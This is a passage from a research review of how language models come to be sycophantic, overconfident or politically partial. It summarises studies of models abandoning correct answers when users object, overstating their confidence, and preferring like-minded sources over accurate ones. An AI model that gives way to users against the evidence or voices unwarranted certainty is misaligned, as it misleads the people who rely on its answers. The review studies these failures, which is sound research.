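Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible. They took 450 of the opinion questions and recorded each model's internal activity on two versions of every question, one ending with the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and one ending with the other letter. The average difference gave a direction v in the model's activity that separates agreement from disagreement. They then scored each training example x as

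s(x) = (a(x) − m) · v

where a(x) is the model's average activity while processing the example, m is the average over all the training data they sampled, and v has length one. A positive score means that the example produces more activity in the direction of agreement than the average example does.

SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3. SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the developers used 7 to 43 times as many examples for SFT as for preference training, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all for SFT. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

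This evidence is suggestive but not causal, as they acknowledge. A high score shows that a text produces activity similar to agreement, not that training on the text makes a model more agreeable. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of maths problems about invented characters, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his three children to the swimming pool. No one in these problems seeks agreement, so the direction may partly track named people and cheerful words. Steering provides only partial support, because adding the direction to a model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic in open conversation but barely affected OLMo 3 at the layer used for scoring.

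Averages may also be the wrong thing to compare, because preference training works on pairs of responses and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. A model could therefore learn a lot from a small but consistent difference within the pairs, even if neither response looks sycophantic.

### Preference data without flattery

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such an effect by changing the data and retraining the model. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." OLMo-3-7B gave up its correct answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% after preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO).

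About half of the pairs used in that stage had not been judged by a human. The developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the chosen responses and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the rejected ones, so that the student would learn from the difference in quality. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the student gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, it gave way 0.6% of the time. The text was the same in both runs, so the difference must come from which responses the training favoured.

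They then trained fifteen students with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving way accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the students. Yet OLMo 3's preference data contain almost no examples that look like giving way. A search found only eleven examples in which a user corrected a fact, and in none of them did the assistant abandon a right answer. The chosen responses agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't help.

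The students seem to have learned a trait of the stronger teacher from responses that don't openly show it. Ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the weaker teacher mattered. But a score of 0.6% may just mean that a model rarely changes its answers, even wrong ones, since the test counts only correct answers that a model abandons.

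This mechanism differs from the usual explanation, that people like to hear they are right and reward models for saying so. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) examined whether human preference data could explain the sycophancy of five leading assistants, and later papers have often assumed that it does. In OLMo 3, preference training made the model give way more even though the data didn't favour flattery.

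The effect also depends on which models write the responses. Tülu 3's developers collected responses from a large pool of models and had a GPT model judge them. Tülu 3's rate of giving way fell slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with responses from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's SycEval score by only 3.3 points. Their rebuttals included an alternative answer and already overturned 60.5% of correct answers after SFT. Blank and colleagues used objections that didn't include an alternative answer. These overturned only 12% of correct answers at the same stage, which left much more room for an increase.

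### Yielding during pretraining

None of this shows when yielding first appears. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the sequence of checkpoints that leads to one released model.

A model early in training may answer badly or hardly at all, which makes it difficult to compare with later checkpoints. Huang and Cai therefore wrote the assistant's first answer themselves. In one case, a narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the planted reply is "wrong". The user then says they are fairly confident that it was acceptable, and the model must give a verdict again. Huang and Cai also ran each of the 240 cases with the opposite verdict planted.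 Planting the first answer gives every checkpoint the same starting point, but a change of verdict can then be either a correction or a mistake.

Models also change verdicts when the user merely says something neutral, so the measure subtracts those changes:

yielding = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after a neutral remark

For OLMo-3 7B, yielding was 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Mid-training then introduced data containing instructions, and yielding rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps.

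Part of this rise comes from a drop in random flipping. At the end of the first stage, the model changed 46% of its planted verdicts after a neutral remark, so it must have changed about 70% after an opposing opinion. By step 2,000, it changed about 32% after a neutral remark and 91% after an opposing opinion. About 21 points of the increase therefore came from the model changing more verdicts after an opposing opinion, and the other 14 came from it changing fewer after a neutral remark.

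The model did not become more trusting of users in general. When the user gave an opinion along with the original question, before any verdict, the opinion's influence stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 throughout the rise. This fits Yao and colleagues' distinction between deferring to a claim and backing down in conversation. OLMo 3 may have learned from the instruction data what assistants do when someone contradicts them. It may also have learned from that data how to follow a labelled dialogue at all, since it failed a comprehension check in the usual chat format early in mid-training.

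Other lineages developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first measured pretraining checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints. Apertus 8B stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, even though its pretraining text included some instruction-style material, and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. So instruction data in pretraining is not always enough to produce the rise seen in OLMo 3. Huang and Cai link the timing to each lineage's data, but they can't isolate the cause because other aspects of training change at the same time.

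In most of the lineages, yielding was present before post-training. Across 29 of them, yielding typically changed by 0.11, in either direction, between the base model and the released one. One version of post-training lowered yielding from the OLMo-3 7B base, and another raised it from the same base.

### How much a model yields, and on which questions

A model can give way equally often before and after post-training, but on different questions. For example, it might give way on 50 of 100 questions each time, with hardly any overlap between the two sets. Huang and Cai found something close to this.

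They tried to predict how strongly each released model would yield on each question from the responses of an earlier checkpoint. Some verdicts are shaky even without pressure, so the prediction started from the earlier checkpoint's responses when nobody objected. They then added its responses under pressure and calculated

I = 1 − (error with the responses under pressure) / (error without them)

The error is the total squared error on held-out questions. If I is 0, knowing where the earlier checkpoint yielded doesn't improve the prediction, and if I is 1, it makes the prediction perfect.

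Base models had a median of 0.03. For the six released models that Huang and Cai compared most closely, the same model's preference-training checkpoint reached 0.85 to 0.98 for moral verdicts under an opposing opinion, while a model post-trained differently from the same base reached at most 0.44. In the peanut cookie case, the opposing opinion raised the flip rate from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, although both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base model.

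One possible explanation is that next-token training gives the model a general tendency to agree with whatever the other speaker has just asserted. This tendency would set the average level of yielding, but how likely the model is to keep its verdict on a particular question would depend on what it has learned about that question. SFT and preference training change many of these individual responses, so they could change which questions the model yields on without changing the average. Consistent with this explanation, five versions of OLMo-3 7B trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept much more of the base model's pattern, with values of I between 0.33 and 0.94.

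Sensible people give way more readily on some questions than on others, for instance more on matters of taste than on whether it is acceptable to poison a friend. If models had learned this distinction from pretraining text and kept it, the pattern of which questions they give way on should have survived post-training better than it did. The habit that survives looks more like a general readiness to go along with people.

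### Directions inside the network

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found internal directions within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, much earlier than any of these changes in behaviour. Of the four traits they studied, the direction for evil had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour still had little effect by the end of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones).

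Moskvoretskii and colleagues found qualitatively similar results for Apertus, where the contrast between representation and behaviour is clearest. Apertus had usable directions for traits like sycophancy from early in pretraining, but it rarely yielded until supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A network needs some representation of these traits just to predict what flatterers write.

Post-training can then strengthen sycophantic tendencies that are already present after pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads, which move information between tokens, before and after instruction tuning. The ten heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion had more than twice as much effect after tuning, while the heads that retrieve the answer to the question hardly changed. This suggests that pretraining contributes to sycophancy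 but does not fully determine it.

### Different tests, different origins

Different tests suggest different origins for sycophancy. Recent open base models agree with a stated opinion at rates well above chance, and do so more often after post-training. Their tendency to drop an answer after a plain objection depends more on the later stages of training, and in OLMo 3 especially on preference training.

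*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tests 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and finds that instruction tuning can make small models easier to talk out of a correct answer but usually makes large ones harder. Studies of three-billion-parameter models may therefore overstate the harm tuning does.

The format can even make a base model's consistency meaningless as evidence about sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that base models held their position in debates more consistently than tuned ones, but also tended to repeat the same output turn after turn. On questions with a false assumption, it found no clear difference between base and tuned models.

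### Assistant dialogues in pretraining text

In OLMo 3, sycophancy rose most sharply with instruction data, so the model may have learned to give way by predicting examples of how assistants behave, rather than how people do. Yang and colleagues note that other language models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data in their three pipelines, and that those models had been through preference training. The same may well be true of instruction data used in mid-training. If so, one model's preference training could influence the next model's base, much as Gupta and colleagues suspected that earlier chat models had shaped Qwen2.5's.

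Yang and colleagues tested the OLMo 3 base model after mid-training, so its 71.6% on opinions can't be attributed to the open web alone.

The spread of chatbot text also does not explain the old disagreement about base models. PaLM's larger base models were sycophantic before ChatGPT came out, and davinci-002 was not sycophantic even though it came out afterward. The explanation does fit davinci, from 2020, which was close to chance, and the three open base models tested by Yang and colleagues, which scored between 71% and 72% on similar questions. But the scoring also differed, since nostalgebraist compared the probabilities of two options and Yang and colleagues had another model judge written replies.

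ELEPHANT allows a more direct comparison with people because it includes advice that human volunteers and paid contributors wrote in response to the same kinds of request. In replies to open-ended questions, people validated the user's feelings 19% of the time and avoided direct guidance 19% of the time. The OLMo 3 base model validated feelings in 26% of its replies and avoided direct guidance in 35%, or 47% and 59% of its coherent replies. After SFT, the rates were 84% and 89%. Hardly any of the increase during SFT looks like imitation of ordinary human advice.

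Accepting the user's assumptions is more likely to be a habit learned from people. Human advisers did it 63% of the time, the base model 86% and the model after SFT 90%. Someone who asks how to make a jealous partner apologise will usually get tips on apologies from both people and models, and will seldom be asked whether the partner was jealous.

Researchers could separate the two sources by replacing the assistant dialogues in mid-training with the same amount of conversation between people, such as interviews and forum arguments, and checking whether yielding still rises.

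## Calibration studies and the language of confidence

How readily a model should defer to a user depends partly on how confident it should be in its first answer. Language models express confidence implicitly, through the probabilities of their answers, and explicitly, through percentages and epistemic markers such as "I'm fairly certain". The two can disagree. For example, a model asked many times what year a castle was finished might answer "1284" 60% of the time and "1294" the other 40%, but write "I'm certain it's 1284" every time it gives that date. Training also shapes the two differently, so a model could copy one from human writers without copying the other.

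### Calibration error

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence, and 22 of them (55%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

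A low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got 67 answers right, so if it had put 67% on every answer, its error would have been zero, but its confidence wouldn't have shown which answers to trust. Many studies therefore also pair every right answer with every wrong one and report how often the right one has the higher confidence, which would be 50% by chance.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

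Suppose 100 web pages give the year in which the castle was finished. Sixty of them give 1284, forty give 1294, and every writer sounds completely sure. For each page, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the year on that page. If the model puts probability q on 1284 and the rest on 1294, its average penalty is

−0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 1.85 if the model copies the majority's certainty and puts 99% on 1284. It is 0.696 at 70% and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at 60%, the share of writers who give that date. A penalty whose average is lowest when the probability equals the actual frequency is called a *proper scoring rule*. Training under this rule on text by a hundred overconfident writers produces a model that is 60% sure, because the model learns from how often they disagree and not from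 how certain they sound.

Pretraining calibrates the model to the text, which calibrates it to the truth only if the answers in the text resemble the right answers. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary trivia but not for popular misconceptions, where most writers make the same mistake.

The argument so far covers single tokens, but the same answer can start with different tokens, as in "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how calibration could extend to meanings. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model gives its most probable answer a total probability of 70% across all wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its penalty by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely, just as moving from 70% to 60% does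 in the castle example. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the penalty. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

How easy the adjustment is depends on the question. It has to begin with the first token, so the network must already be able to estimate how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer. It can probably do this for a capital city, but not for a maths problem that takes ten steps to solve. This part of the theory rests on partial proofs and experiments.

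### Base models, post-training and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers gave each model five example questions with answers, then a new question, and sampled 50 replies. They grouped replies with the same meaning, took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia questions and two of maths problems.

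Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case. Model size made no clear difference to calibration. A small base model gets more answers wrong than a large one, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower by about the right amount.

In earlier work, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did find that calibration improved with model size, and also with the number of examples in the prompt. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability of an option's letter, and small models may have had trouble with that format. Calibration also got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above".

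Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were too confident. To find out which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training with DPO. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between a chosen and a rejected response, and nothing in that objective keeps its confidence at 60% when it is right 60% of the time. The comparison covers versions of only one model, but it is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training changed models' leads far more than their accuracy.

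The damage may be fairly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a temperature adjustment, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule. The training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence while mostly preserving which answers they were more confident in.

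Base models also lost their calibration on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, but they became underconfident. In 50 attempts at a problem, a model might reach the correct answer 28 times and give a dozen different wrong answers in the other 22. Its confidence is then 56%, although the most common answer is right on nearly every problem. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer maths problems immediately.

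According to the theory, this happens because a model can't predict the result of its reasoning before it has done any. The researchers tested this on five Qwen2.5 base models by training a small add-on for each to produce, directly from the question, the answers the model would normally reach. The add-on failed in the cases with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model had to answer in full sentences. Calibration was poor in those cases and good in the rest.

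Imitation would not easily produce this pattern, because nothing suggests that people who show their working in maths are less confident about the result than people who give only the answer.

### How the scoring rule treats words of confidence

A user who asks once and gets the reply "1284" can't see that the model gave that answer a 60% probability. The user sees only what the model writes about its confidence, and the proper scoring rule affects that text differently.

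When a page contains the sentence "I'm 90% sure it's 1284", training penalises the model for failing to predict the "90". The best prediction depends on how often writers put "90" in such a place, not on how often those writers are right. If people who claim to be 90% sure are right 60% of the time, a well-trained base model will learn to write "90%" where they would, and will reproduce their overconfidence. Imitation could therefore distort what a model writes about its confidence, even though the same training keeps the probabilities it assigns to its answers well calibrated.

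### Certainty in questions, doubt in answers

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found signs of such imitation. They inserted fifty epistemic markers after trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and had models complete the answer. Confident phrases led to fewer correct answers than hedges. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On one set, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Hedges also led to more correct answers than emphatic phrases in five of the six models tested, including GPT-4, where the gap was about three points.

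They looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. They counted how often two phrases of each kind appeared per million words in its section from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who don't know the answer often write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who do know tend to politely write "I think this should work". In terms of the mixture formula, "I'm sure" is evidence that the writer is asking for help.

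Something similar may be true of percentages. GPT-3 usually did best after phrases containing a figure between 70% and 90%, and worse after "100%". Of 100 uses of "100%" sampled from the Pile, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

These counts make imitation plausible, but nobody retrained a model on altered text to test it. Much of the gap in accuracy came from verbs such as "realize" and "know". On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. A sentence that begins "We realize it's" is more likely to continue with "a difficult question" than with the name of a city, so the model may have been predicting a different kind of sentence rather than a less reliable speaker. Zhou and colleagues' finding that a phrase's predictability was unrelated to accuracy doesn't rule this out.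 GPT-3 also scored 63% on the trivia set with no marker, better than after either of the two phrases above.

### The markers that models choose

The words a chatbot uses to express confidence in its answers change with training. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked older GPT and Llama-2 models to answer questions and express their level of certainty. The base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, whereas the versions trained on human preferences did the opposite. About 47% of the confident answers from the public chatbots in the study were wrong.

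The study also examined a reward model, which scores responses during preference training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human preference data used to train such models, expressions of doubt were slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%), and so were expressions of certainty. The annotators therefore seem mostly to have disliked hedging rather than favored confident language, but a model that learns to avoid hedges will still sound confident in all its answers.

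If models learn their expressions of doubt from pretraining text, those that are common in the text should also be common in the models' answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) ranks such expressions by frequency in several public corpora and in the answers of six commercial models, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. It was between 0.33 and 0.53, meaning that the rankings agreed on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the pairs. For percentages, tau was lower, at 0.06 to 0.47.

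This is weak evidence of a copied habit, because it isn't known whether the corpora were in the models' training data, and because anyone who writes ordinary English will use "probably" more often than "conceivably", however carefully they choose between them.

In another, more informative experiment, Ulmer and colleagues asked the models the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both ways. Their calibration also changed drastically between settings. People also adapt their hedging to the listener's status, so the repertoire hypothesis seems to apply to expressions of doubt. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from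 pretraining, because all six models had also undergone later training.

Stated percentages also tend to be crude. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models without special training state confidence scores that cluster on a few values and separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. People prefer round numbers, so models may have learned this clustering from them.

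### Private meanings for "perhaps"

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but consistently enough that a user could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each sentence with an uncertainty marker such as "perhaps", they sampled further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's implicit confidence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences with "perhaps" to find what level of confidence the word stands for in that model.

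For new sentences from the same set of questions, these averages predicted a model's confidence with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different markers were also close together, so a model's choice between "perhaps" and "probably" revealed little about its confidence.

Most models ranked the markers in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once the researchers left out sentences without a marker. Models seem somewhat able to judge when to hedge, but poor at choosing which hedge to use.

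### Tracing stated confidence to training documents

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training text that influenced particular confidence statements. Their method, TracVC, first asks a model a question, then asks for the probability that its answer is correct. A search engine finds ten training documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. The first ten might be about the escape from Alcatraz, for example, and the second ten about confidence scores in general.

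The method then estimates how much each document influenced the model. It compares the document's gradient with the gradient from the whole test exchange:

influence = (document gradient · test gradient) / (length of document gradient × length of test gradient)

The result is close to 1 if training on the document would change the network's weights in the same direction as training on the exchange, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. To reduce computation, the researchers calculated gradients only for the input layer.

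For each question, pairing each of ten documents about the content with each of ten about confidence gives 100 pairs. The study's content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content document has more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence document does. A ratio below 1 means that text about confidence tends to have more influence than text about the subject. The table shows the ratios over all five sets of questions, including a version in which the researchers removed the model's stated probability from the test exchange.

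| Model | Ratio | Share of pairs in which content had more influence | Ratio without the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |

Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of certainty without basing its confidence on the subject. They also found that post-training seldom moved a model from one side of 1 to the other, which they take as a hint that pretraining determines which side a model falls on. But that comparison used only documents from the post-training data.

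The last column of the table is a bigger problem for this interpretation, because removing the stated probability hardly changed the ratios. Xia and colleagues consider this a sign of robustness, but a ratio that is nearly the same without the stated confidence can't explain much about why the model chose 0.9 and not 0.6. It may mostly reflect how similar each kind of document is to the exchange as a whole. The search also finds only documents with matching words, and the differences between models are modest.

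Even a reliable ratio below 1 would not show that the model's stated confidence was uninformative. A model has to learn how to respond to a request for a probability, and text about confidence is an obvious source. It could learn the format from that text and still base the number on an assessment of its answer.

### An internal check of the answer

There is good evidence that models make such an assessment. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed models a question and their own earlier answer, and asked how confident they were. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from the same group, includes a prompt of this kind, with ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

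In Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the study, information about confidence was already present at the line break right after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. If models only imitated confident language, we would not expect this information to appear before the request.

To test whether this information affects the model's confidence rating, the researchers copied the network's activity at the line break from one case to another. Copying activity from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between cases with similar confidence did not shift the rating in this way. In a shorter version of the prompt, the researchers also blocked the network's access to the line break when it produced the rating, which changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking direct access to the question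 and answer changed only about 10%, no more than in a control test.

The model's stated confidence reflected more than the probability of its answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%.

So stated confidence is not only a matter of wording, at least in this model. But the check was not especially good at detecting mistakes. Gemma's stated confidence was higher for the right answer in 71% of pairs, slightly worse than the 75% achieved by the average token probability. Kumaran and colleagues found similar signs of a check in two other models but did not compare stages of training, so the check could come from pretraining or later training. It might even depend partly on cues learned from human writers, who tend to hedge about obscure people and places.

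*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) may explain why models with such a check still express too much confidence. In instruction-tuned models, it identifies a small group of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Changing ten of them improved calibration considerably. If both studies are right, the network assesses its answer reasonably well but then overstates its confidence in words. Post-training could cause the overstatement, but *Wired for Overconfidence* did not test base models.

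### What comes from the text and what from the objective

Base models are calibrated on both trivia and maths, so their calibration counts as an epistemic habit by the definition used here. But a model can learn this habit from writers who don't have it. In the castle example, the model ends up at 60% whether the hundred writers are boastful or modest, provided they disagree in the same proportions. If most writers share a mistake, the model will be too confident in it, but it will have learned a false belief from them rather than a bad habit of reasoning.

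Text probably has much more influence on the language of confidence. Models have to learn from examples which phrases and round numbers people use and when they hedge. Early base models hedge like people answering questions on Stack Exchange. The assertive tone of chatbots seems to come mainly from preference training.

The effect of preference training depends on how a model expresses its confidence, though. Ulmer and colleagues report that a 2023 study found that, after training on human feedback, token probabilities were less well calibrated but stated percentages were better calibrated. Developers can also train models directly to state their confidence more accurately.

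It is still unclear whether models learn to connect their internal check with words in pretraining, from writers who hedge when they have reason to, or only in post-training. To find out, researchers could pretrain two small models on the same claims but swap hedges with expressions of certainty in one corpus. If the account above is right, the two models' answers should be about equally well calibrated. But if pretraining teaches the connection, the model trained on the swapped corpus should write "I'm certain" when it is least sure.

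## Persona and community studies of motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means demanding more evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. A football fan might want three camera angles before conceding that the home striker dived, yet accept one blurry photograph as proof that the visiting striker did. This differs from poor calibration, in which a model is too confident or not confident enough regardless of the answer.

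To detect motivated reasoning in a language model, researchers need to know which conclusion the model would favor. They can test whether the ordinary assistant has such preferences, or have the model write as someone whose preferences are obvious, such as a Republican or a Russian war blogger.

### Models without a persona

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four American experiments on political opinion with ten models. The paper calls these "base LLMs", meaning models without a persona, but all ten had been post-trained, so none was a base model in the usual sense.

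In one experiment, on a 2007 energy law, the original experimenters told some participants they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which makes people more eager to agree with their party. They told others they would have to justify their opinion, which should make them more eager to get it right. Of the other three experiments, one dealt with fracking and carbon nanotubes, one with oil drilling and immigration, and one with tax cuts and an education bill. These gave people a reason to take sides by politicising the science, describing the parties as far apart, or making the issue personally important.

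Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and asked them to rate their support as a number. They then compared how the experimental conditions ranked for people and for each model, using Kendall's tau, where 1 again means identical rankings. The models answered often enough for 22 comparisons. Only three showed a statistically significant match, and the closest was GPT-4o mini on the energy law, with a tau of 0.53.

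These models did not react as people do, but that doesn't show they are impartial. The manipulations work on people because people belong to parties. An assistant without a party has nothing to defend when asked to justify its party affiliation. The human averages are also noisy, so even a second group of people would not have matched them perfectly.

Many answers were also missing. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a comparison if it left more than 10% of prompts unanswered in any condition, and only three models stayed within that limit in all four experiments. In the energy experiment, three models failed to answer at different rates depending on the motivation in the prompt. The cue, which changes people's opinions, may therefore have affected whether these models gave one.

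In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the arguments on each side. People's support for a policy closely followed the rated strength of its arguments, with a tau of 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. The link was weaker in every model. The models may have paid less attention to the arguments. But people also tend to rate an argument as strong because they like its conclusion, so the weaker link could equally mean that the models' ratings were less biased.

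Giving some of the models demographic profiles did not produce the human pattern either, though Pate and colleagues tried this in only one experiment. They contrast their findings with earlier studies in which models showed something like motivated reasoning after researchers assigned them a political affiliation or an occupation.

### Partisan personas and persuasive messages

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues asked six small chat models how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used a persuasion technique: a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear. The prompt told the model that it was a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media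 user.

The fitted average ratings for the tweets were as follows.

| Persona | Tweets without a technique | Tweets with a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The two partisan personas differed by less than 0.1 on plain tweets and by about 1 on persuasive ones. For news, the gap grew only from 0.24 to 0.52.

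This would be motivated reasoning if the right-leaning persona overlooked loaded language because it liked what the tweets said. But the fitted statistical model has no term for which side a tweet favours. The persuasive tweets may have expressed more views that language models associate with the right, or the language models may expect right-leaning users to enjoy slogans. Researchers could test these explanations with pairs of tweets that use the same slogan against opposite sides.

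Antelmi and colleagues also caution that such a rating is not a change of belief. A model that answers as a right-leaning user is predicting what such a user would endorse, which fits the repertoire hypothesis and reveals little about the model's own standards. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this reading and reports that personas change the political positions models express, apparently through learned associations with a persona's occupation and interests.

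The predictions aren't always good, however. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to explain their judgments of hate speech while using different demographic personas. The models gave similar explanations across personas, and the personas did not match the real groups they represented.

### Choosing sources by their politics

A stricter test has the persona choose between a source that agrees with its politics and one that is more often right. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) adapted such a test from an experiment with people. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B political preferences and let the models learn about four sources. Each source expressed political views and judged whether sentences contained a pattern called "Merlin". The researchers had labelled the sentences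 at random, so a model could do well only by following a source with a good record.

Two of the sources were right about Merlin 80% of the time, and the other two were right 50% of the time. Within each pair, one source usually shared the model's politics and the other usually didn't. Given a choice between a like-minded source with 50% accuracy and an opposed source with 80%, GPT-3.5 chose the like-minded one 72% of the time, Qwen2.5 83% and Llama 3 89%.

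On a true-or-false question, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence, while one that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4. The models therefore chose political agreement over useful evidence, unless they failed to notice the difference in accuracy, which is possible because each agent had only 20 learning trials.

Reminding the models to aim for accuracy helps distinguish between these explanations. The reminder lowered Qwen2.5's preference for the like-minded source from 83% to 65%, so the model must have detected something about the sources' accuracy. GPT-3.5 improved by about five points and Llama 3 by less than one. But a prompt describing the model as open to people of all parties raised the preference for the like-minded source to 91% in Llama 3 and 95% in Qwen2.5.

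Borah and colleagues also had groups of four agents from the same party discuss whether political news items were true, and the agents' accuracy fell afterward. Reminders raised the final accuracy of all three models, for example from 40% to 52% for Democratic agents based on Qwen2.5. Mixing the parties helped about as much. In one round, the researchers told the agents to convince one another, so shared beliefs may not be the only reason accuracy fell.

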